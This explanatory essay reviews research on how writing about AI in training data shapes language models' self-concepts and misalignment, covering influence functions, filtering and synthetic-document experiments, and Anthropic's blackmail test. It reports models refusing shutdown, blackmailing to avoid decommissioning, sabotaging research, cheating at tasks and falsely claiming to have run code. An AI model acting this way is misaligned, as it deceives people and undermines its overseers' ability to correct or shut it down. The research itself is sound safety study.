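When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". People have always written about themselves this way, so the wording doesn't point to any period, and it doesn't come from writing about AI. The same is true of the promise a Claude model made while running a vending-machine business, when it told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Apple introduced that computer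 in 2006, so the text behind the claim must date from then or later, but it is text about programmers.

Fear of shutdown is another poor clue to where a model's self-description comes from. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the company's LaMDA model wrote that it had a deep fear of being switched off. LaMDA can't have learned this from the flood of chatbot transcripts that followed ChatGPT's release, which came later. But it could have learned it from older fiction, such as HAL's fear in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or from what people have written about their own fear of dying.

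A product name is a much better clue to the age of the source text. In December 2024, users of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, noticed that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. It could only have learned this from text written in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The date doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, though. Pretraining could have included ChatGPT conversations from the web, or DeepSeek could have included some in post-training, deliberately or by accident. The phrase counts for OLMo 2 are a reason to suspect post-training first, though newer web crawls probably contain far more chatbot text than Dolma does. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots does influence the personas of current ones, but they don't say how much.

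### Hal in the training text

Influence functions connect outputs to training texts more directly. Without retraining the model, they estimate how much more or less probable an output would become if a given text had slightly more weight in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had tried them on before had 300 million.

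The calculation compares two small changes to the model's parameters, the one that would make the output more probable and the one that training on the text would cause. If the changes point the same way, the text gets a positive score:

influence of text z ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the log-probability of the output and L(z) is the model's error on the text. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which each of these rises fastest, and the minus sign is there because training reduces error. The middle term gives less weight to changes that would disturb the model's other predictions, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

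One of the outputs was an early version of Anthropic's assistant responding to a user who said an experiment was over and asked if it consented to being shut down. The assistant did not consent, and said it enjoyed living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the texts with the highest scores were mostly science fiction about humanlike AIs, often ones that want to survive. The top text was a scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave behind a computer named Hal, who says he enjoys working with human beings. The characters' names identify the scene as part of *2010: Odyssey Two*, Clarke's 1982 sequel to *2001*.

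Another high-scoring text had no machine in it and described a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to move away from a snake. So the refusal seems to come partly from stories about human survival also. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared words with the refusal. One was about Anglican churches in America that had grown accustomed to "existing" without a bishop.

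The researchers also traced two answers in which the assistant played a dangerous AI. In one, it planned a paperclip factory, including defences against attempts to stop production. In the other, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For both, the top texts were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article argues that a robot told to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch. Omohundro made the same argument about a chess robot in 2008, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the coffee version in the 2010s. Another article shares its page with a summary of a paper on the Green New Deal, so the page is probably from around 2019. In these two cases, arguments from before 2010 apparently reached the model through later pages.

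Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences in the training text they searched, so copying doesn't explain the results. They did find that the order of ideas matters. In a test with an invented country, a sentence strongly influenced the matching answer when it mentioned the office before naming the first president, but had much less influence when the name came first. If the same holds for stories, a scene in which someone threatens to switch off a computer and the computer then pleads is in the right order to teach a model to refuse shutdown.

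This is still weak evidence about which period's texts had the most influence. The researchers calculated the scores on the pretrained model, but the assistant that wrote the answers had also been through post-training, the stage that mattered most for OLMo 2. The researchers could also search only part of the corpus. Influence was spread over many texts, and thousands of recent pages with low scores could easily outweigh one novel at the top of the list. Comparing periods would require adding up the scores of all the texts from each one.

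### Love stories about robots

A model trained on frightening stories about machines can still write cheerful ones. In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave people and models the same task of continuing a story in which a human creates an artificial human, and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. In June 2019, before chatbots could have helped them, 250 Americans wrote one story each. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 each.

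The human stories dealt with loneliness, grief, obsession and violence, as well as love. In one, a man buys an android the clothes his dead partner used to wear. The models' stories were hard to tell apart. They tended to begin with "Once upon a time" in a faraway city of the future, where a brilliant scientist builds a perfect companion, and ended with a lesson, such as that love knows no boundaries. They were overwhelmingly positive about technology, and few of the romances failed.

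Beguš used the hidden-name test from *Speak, Memory* and concluded that both models had memorised at least parts of *Frankenstein* and of the scripts for *Metropolis*, *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, so ignorance of other plots can't be the reason. The human writers named several of the same works as influences. Post-training may have made the models prefer happy endings, much as Beguš assumes it made GPT-4's characters more equal in gender and sexuality. But the prompt asked for a love story, so we shouldn't expect many killer robots. Both models were also trained on text from before ChatGPT, and newer ones may write differently.

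### Isn't this just what developers choose?

Developers largely decide how an assistant answers direct questions about itself, such as "Are you conscious?", so those answers have little to do with the web.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) compared 115 models from more than 25 developers in 4,595 conversations. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then answered a survey about the quality of its thinking while it wrote. Another model judged whether the first had denied having preferences or experiences.

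The answers depended heavily on who made the model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials 82 to 95% of the time, both when choosing a prompt and in the survey, and the OLMo 2 models did so 82 to 87% of the time. Meta's Llama models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave denials 5% of the time when choosing a prompt but 85% of the time in the survey. These developers all train on large amounts of web text, much of it presumably the same, so differences this large more likely come from post-training.

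The survey also shows that OLMo 2, the main model in *Who Put the I in AI?*, is not typical. Of the 115 models, 84 gave denials at most a quarter of the time at either point. DeTure, who wrote the paper with Claude, regards the denials as trained misrepresentation. That assumes the models have preferences to misrepresent, but the comparison between developers is useful whether or not they do. A greater worry is that the survey's introduction cites research on AI introspection, which may have encouraged some models to report experiences.

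A model's uncertainty about itself also looks like a developer's choice. In its published constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question. OLMo 2 had no such instruction, and Šekrst's program detected hedging in only 12 of the released model's 1,250 continuations.

The objection is weaker where developers haven't supplied an answer. The Allen Institute probably didn't intend OLMo 2 to write about birdsong in its own diary, and Anthropic probably didn't intend Claude to describe itself wearing a blazer. Even a trained answer can change with the prompt. The training stages after supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 2 less likely to claim to be conscious when asked plainly. But when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it made that claim 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% of the time in the released version.

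Developers also get some of their example conversations from elsewhere. If these come from another company's chatbot, they include its way of describing itself, and the developers may not notice until their own model gives the wrong name. Some of the traits developers want are rare in stories, so they can't rely on fiction for examples. Marks and colleagues mention being comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working with many copies of oneself.

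### What "I" refers to

The origin of a model's self-descriptions matters more if they affect anything else. In October 2026, Hao and Ho tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, using five open models that had already been through post-training. They gave separate copies of each model 1,200 short questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to. One copy learned that it is its weights (its trained parameters), and others learned that they are a running process, a whole family of models, an objective or a set of preferences. The answers contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

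The researchers then described a maintainer who proposes to delete or replace one of these things, and asked the model to approve or reject the plan. In another scenario, the plan was to make a copy of the model that would serve no purpose.

| What the model learned that it is | Rise in rejections of a plan to end that thing | Approval of copying itself |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | – | 15% |
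| Its weights | 45 points | 53% |
| This running process | 52 points | 24% |
| Its model family | 27 points | 42% |
| Its objective | 8 points | 43% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 45% |

The training didn't make the models more protective in general. Of the 20 changes in how often they rejected plans to end something else, 14 were decreases. A model that had learned it was its weights approved of being shut down and deleted 74% of the time when an identical copy was running elsewhere.

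The fourth identity, a machine that simply is its goal, is close to the one futurists described before 2010, and Hao and Ho cite Omohundro's 2008 paper for it. Under Omohundro's argument, such a machine would strongly resist losing its goal, yet this version had the smallest rise in rejections. The untrained models may already have rejected most plans to replace their objective, leaving little room for an increase. The effect was much clearer in a different scenario, where the models could decide how to configure a more capable successor. The untrained models made it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that had learned they were their objective did so 46% of the time, and in 44% of cases they trained the successor as a continuation of themselves.

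These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also taught the identities as the model's own replies, so the same sentences might have a much weaker effect if they appeared in training text from a 1999 mailing list.

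## Does changing the AI text in training change how a model behaves?

Influence scores can suggest which texts contributed to a model's answer, but they don't show whether the model would have answered differently without them. The direct way to find out is to change the text and train again. Several groups did this in 2026. They agree that text about AI can change how a model answers test questions, but not on how much of the effect remains after later training or carries over to realistic tasks.

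### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner published an essay arguing that writing about dangerous AI might help to make AI dangerous. Tice and colleagues, who set out to test the idea, take their name for it, "self-fulfilling misalignment", from him. The argument has four steps:

1. The web contains a great deal of text in which AIs deceive people, gather power or resist being switched off.
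2. A model that learns to predict this text comes to expect such behavior from AIs.
3. Post-training teaches the model that it is an AI.
4. The model then does what it expects an AI to do.

The experiment with Pangolin, the invented chatbot that answers in German, makes the last step plausible, though answering in German is harmless and nothing in post-training discouraged it. Turner also worried that text about how people monitor AIs could help a model evade the monitoring. The experiments described here tested only Turner's first worry.

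### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models were meant to differ only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described badly behaved AIs in one case and well-behaved AIs in the other.

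The documents closely matched most of the test questions. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the bad action, and about as many in which it takes the good one. The documents were research papers, news stories, lectures, science-fiction passages and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the training also affected answers to questions the documents weren't written for.

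| Training text | Misalignment rate, article questions | Misalignment rate, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question has two options, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The 45% for ordinary web text therefore indicates hardly any overall preference, not a strong tendency to misbehave, although the model may have had firm preferences on particular questions that cancelled out. This model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The researchers presented each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the gap between the first two rows could come from the filtered model choosing more by the content of the options.

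The second row matters most for the question of old text, because it is the only one that changes the human-written part of the training data. Removing that writing lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the blocklist also removed a lot of text on other subjects, and the researchers trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000. The unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, so that model may also differ from the others in small ways unrelated to its text.

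The added documents had very unequal effects. The good ones cut the rate by 36 points on the article questions, while the bad ones raised it by 6 and did nothing on the textbook questions. A rough calculation shows how odd this is. Suppose that the model simply averages the behavior in everything it has read about a situation, and that the added documents have a weight w in that average:

- Good documents: 45% × (1 − w) = 9%, so w = 80%
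- Bad documents: 45% × (1 − w) + 100% × w = 51%, so w ≈ 11%

The two sets are about the same size and cover the same situations, so simple averaging should give them the same weight, but the model evidently didn't weight them equally. The bad options may be so plainly wrong that everything else the model had read about right and wrong made it less likely to choose them. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the bad option less than 1% of the time. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, which a model trained without AI discourse would hardly ever have seen.

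### The model that read about bad AIs and improved

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The next table gives the rates on the article questions before and after post-training. In the later test, the prompt told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The table also includes two models that received their synthetic documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, and about a tenth as many.

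| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 28% |
| Good documents throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good documents at the end only | 1% | 9% |
| Bad documents throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad documents at the end only | 74% | 43% |

The good documents kept most of their advantage. Surprisingly, the model with bad documents throughout its training (fifth row) ended up behaving better than the model with none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to find and suppress in post-training, and cite similar results for toxic text. They admit the details are hard to explain. The same model's rate of bad behavior had already dropped early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on the same proportion of bad documents as before.

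This result fits poorly with the hypothesis. Stories about rebellious robots are spread throughout a pretraining corpus, much as the bad documents were in the fifth row, and those documents seem to have done no lasting harm. Yet the model with most natural AI text removed finished slightly ahead of the one that kept it. Each version was trained only once, so it is hard to say which comparison to trust.

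The good documents also seem less impressive when compared with other open models, which Tice and colleagues tested with the same prompt. OLMo 2 chose the bad option 8% of the time, OLMo 3 13% and Llama 2 19%. All are about the same size, and none was trained on these documents. OLMo 3's post-training used much of the same data as the experiment, then added reinforcement learning. Models trained on ordinary web text can evidently reach low rates by other means, and the 34% is a weak baseline.

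The improvement was also narrow. On a standard personality test, the four models hardly differed on traits such as agreeableness. More seriously, the good documents didn't protect against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad advice makes it behave badly in general. The researchers trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every one became broadly misaligned. After the financial advice, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. By contrast, harmless further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions barely changed the rates.

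Documents that target the cause of the problem may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on models that learn to cheat at tasks and then misbehave more widely. Pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad prevented the wider misbehavior.

### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether the effect extends to more realistic tasks. It tried Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small model from 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on 340 million about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, which used reinforcement learning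 on mathematics and code. They had no safety training, because it could have masked the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller, and all three chose the good option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had. Their scores were closer on the textbook questions than on the article questions.

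The order did not hold in seven chat tests, on topics such as obeying OpenAI's published rules for its models and deceiving users in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. On five of these tests, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs did about equally well. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on text about bad AIs did better. In the tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models had about the same average score.

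Models trained on extra documents about either kind of AI never scored worse in chat than models trained without them, and they scored substantially better on two tests. The OpenAI team suggests that the documents make the idea of misbehavior more prominent, which could help a model learn good habits during reinforcement learning. They also mention the less welcome possibility that the documents help a model notice when it is being tested.

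One of the two tests with a substantial benefit was about blackmail. The model trained on extra documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on extra documents about bad AIs, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model trained on documents about bad AIs did no worse than the one with no extra documents, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

### Blackmail and the name Claude

In 2025 Anthropic published the blackmail test, a set of scenarios in which a model working as an agent reads in a company's emails that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic tried 16 models, and Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios.

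In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behavior: Anthropic's training in good behavior was accidentally rewarding it, other parts of the training were producing it as a side effect, or the safety training had a gap. They settled on the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI.

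In a scenario where the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high for Claude. This fits the persona selection model, since a different name seems to make the AI less likely to act as the character it was trained to be.

The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They had a base model write stories about superintelligent AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, followed by ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misconduct. In a larger experiment, a mixture of documents about the constitution and positive stories cut the blackmail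 rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as they added more documents, up to about 350 million tokens.

Some of the stories were meant to show good "mental health", such as an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychology matters, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

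The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning, which had made the differences less clear at OpenAI. However, Anthropic chose tasks for this stage that teach a model to avoid harm, so this training encouraged the same behavior as the documents.

A much smaller set of chat examples worked at least as well. In each one, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Training on three million tokens of these examples cut Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced it only to 15%, even with ten times as much text. The blackmail experiment started from a different model and a much higher rate, so the figures for advice and stories aren't directly comparable.

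### Was science fiction to blame?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model most likely learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed the behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" and said that post-training at the time had made it neither worse nor better.

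These claims differ because "internet text" covers safety essays, news stories and social media as well as science fiction. Elon Musk took the statement to be about the essays and asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky. He added that he might be partly responsible himself.

Three pieces of evidence support the claim about fiction. The name experiment suggests that the model represents how AIs behave separately from how Claude behaves. Stories that didn't mention blackmail still changed the behavior. And when Grosse and colleagues traced an older assistant's refusal to be shut down back to its training text, science fiction ranked as the most influential.

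None of this evidence shows that fiction in particular caused the blackmail. Training on these stories could have helped without reversing the cause, and the stories included the contents of the constitution as well as a happier picture of AI. The researchers didn't remove any science fiction or compare its effect with the effects of safety essays or crime novels. The name experiment would have come out the same way if the model had learned what to expect of AIs from newspapers.

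The model's stated reasons resemble futurist essays more than science fiction. In a typical example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model has the goal of serving American interests and reasons that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This is closer to the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot than to HAL's fear. The resemblance isn't strong evidence that futurist essays shaped the behavior either, since the prompt supplied the goal and a capable model could work out the rest without having read anything about AI.

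Another finding counts against the simplest version of the idea that Claude was acting out a drama, the version in which the model knows it is writing fiction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's original experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test. A model that was knowingly playing a part might be expected to do so more when it thought the situation was invented. The finding doesn't rule out the idea altogether, because characters in a story also believe their situation is real, and a model that suspects a test has a good reason to behave.

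A rival explanation doesn't involve stories. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that developers train assistants both to obey users and to be suspicious of them, and that a model under threat resolves the contradiction by acting against people. The idea comes from Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*, which explains that HAL killed because its orders conflicted. Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against this explanation because it suggests that later training isn't the source of the problem.

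Two results would seriously weaken the science-fiction explanation. A model trained without science fiction might blackmail just as often. Or a model might blackmail just as often when writing as a human employee about to lose a job, which would mean it was drawing on what it knows about desperate people. Nobody appears to have published either test.

### Why the results disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
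|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | Claude Haiku and Sonnet class |
| Added text | Up to 5.5 billion tokens, matched to the test | 340 million tokens of the same documents | Up to about 350 million tokens on the constitution, with stories |
| Later training | Chat examples and preferences | Reasoning, with no safety training | Chat examples, and in one experiment tasks about avoiding harm |
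| Main test | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chat and agents | Agents tempted to misbehave |
| Effect | Large | Only on multiple choice | Large |

The results depend partly on how closely the training text resembles the test. OpenAI found that Tice and colleagues' documents had less effect on questions that were less similar to the ones they were written to match. But Anthropic's stories still worked even though they had little in common with the blackmail scenario.

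The kind of document also seems to matter, though the results are confusing. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories. One was out-of-copyright novels with an AI written into them, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Both did much worse than the matched documents. The researchers suspect that stories devote too many words to plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply the example of a friendly companion on a raft to a decision about its successor. Anthropic's stories may have worked because Claude was capable enough to make that connection. The stories also explained the AI's reasons, and the other documents in the mixture described the same character directly.

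The best evidence on later training comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used an invented world so that web text couldn't affect the results. In this world, a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the lowest price. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

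The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the assignments, or 2%, changed to favor the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but still described and endorsed it in conversation. On another model, using reinforcement learning instead of worked examples reduced the documents' advantage from 34% to 8%. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew.

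Some of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but never in the worked examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The effect weakened when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those rules with general descriptions. Much of the web's text about AI is also description, which is a reason to expect it to have a modest effect.

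This evidence suggests that early training text affects a model most where later training gives no clear answer, and that a little contrary evidence can override its effect. That agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' account of a gap in safety training. It fits OpenAI's experiment less well, because the models there had no safety training and the documents should have been especially likely to show an effect. Perhaps reasoning training gives a model enough hints about how to behave, or perhaps 340 million tokens was too little, as the OpenAI team says it might have been.

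The evidence is also mixed on when in training such text has the most effect. In Tice and colleagues' base models, a small number of documents at the end of training had a larger effect than ten times as many spread throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found nearly the reverse. It inserted short moral reflections, written in an assistant's voice, into about 10% of a corpus. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on them from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas, but one trained on them only at the end did not. Starting early gave an advantage of 19 points, compared with about 4 for a smaller model trained on less text. This advantage depended on post-training that used the same voice, which may be why Tice and colleagues, who used ordinary post-training, saw less benefit from starting early.

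Midtraining data consists largely of recent and synthetic writing. If the text a model trains on last has the most influence, then newer accounts of AI have more influence, relative to older ones, than their share of the corpus suggests.

### Nobody changed the date

None of the three main studies varied when the text was written. Tice and colleagues removed all the AI discourse their blocklist could recognise, regardless of its age. The blocklist is better at catching modern vocabulary, so its effect probably comes mostly from removing text written after 2010. Recent models wrote the synthetic documents in all three studies, and Anthropic instructed Claude to leave out dates so that its documents would contain fewer invented facts.

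The test questions are just as recent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article-set questions from 53 posts on Anthropic's blog, 33 from the safety organisation Redwood Research, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 24 podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the near future. The textbook came out in 2024. A model could score well on these questions and still think of robots the way people did in the 1960s.

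The ideas in the questions are older than the wording. The bad options mostly involve self-preservation, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which Omohundro listed as basic drives in 2008. In that sense, Tice and colleagues tested whether a model behaves as an argument from before 2010 describes, using text that restates the argument for the 2020s. The rewritten novels come closest to old text because they present a modern idea of a good AI in 19th-century prose. They had little effect, but they differed from the other documents in so many ways that the age of the prose isn't the likely reason.

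### Remove it, add to it or leave it alone

Developers who accept that AI text affects behavior still have to decide what to do about it. Some people want them to remove frightening text about AI from training data and add millions of pages about AIs that help and protect people.

Adding text has worked better than filtering it so far. In Tice and colleagues' base models, filtering alone lowered the misalignment rate to 31%, adding good documents lowered it to 9%, and doing both lowered it to 4%. After post-training, the models given good documents had a rate of 9% without filtering and 7% with it. That small gain hardly justifies such a blunt filter. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out particular texts, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

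Adding text also has drawbacks. Average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 points in Tice and colleagues' models. Baines and colleagues cite a finding that models can fail to learn the negations in a document, so a page that says AIs do not want power might teach a model that they do. People may also have written too little that is positive about superhuman AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a warning from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the problem could get much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because text about superhuman AI is far more negative. Finn, who studies the imagination, responded to Anthropic's results by calling for better stories about AI.

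The case for leaving the corpus alone is that later training can do a lot by itself. OLMo 2 reached 8% without special documents, Anthropic's ethical advice worked with only 3 million tokens, and 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens about a charter. But that last result also suggests that a few careless examples could undo good training as easily as bad. Post-training also can't cover every situation, which is how Anthropic explains the blackmail. And it may leave intact what the model learned from the older material. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training changes how a model expresses a trait without erasing the internal pattern that pretraining formed.

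Baines and colleagues review several newer studies from 2026. In one, Desiree Cho and colleagues found that documents about a constitution helped in a number of settings, but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure. Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to say that such documents can solve the hardest problems in alignment, though they note that AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

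Almost nobody in this debate proposes that people stop writing about AI risks. Turner argues that developers should change the training data and leave human conversation alone, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens. Developers can drop an essay from a corpus without implying that it was wrong to write it, and self-censorship now would not remove the essays and novels that already exist.

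Some of his readers doubt that even a perfectly clean corpus would help for long, because a sufficiently capable model could reach Omohundro's conclusions without having read about them. Researchers also want AI systems to help make later systems safe, and a model that had never read about how AIs go wrong would be poor at that job.
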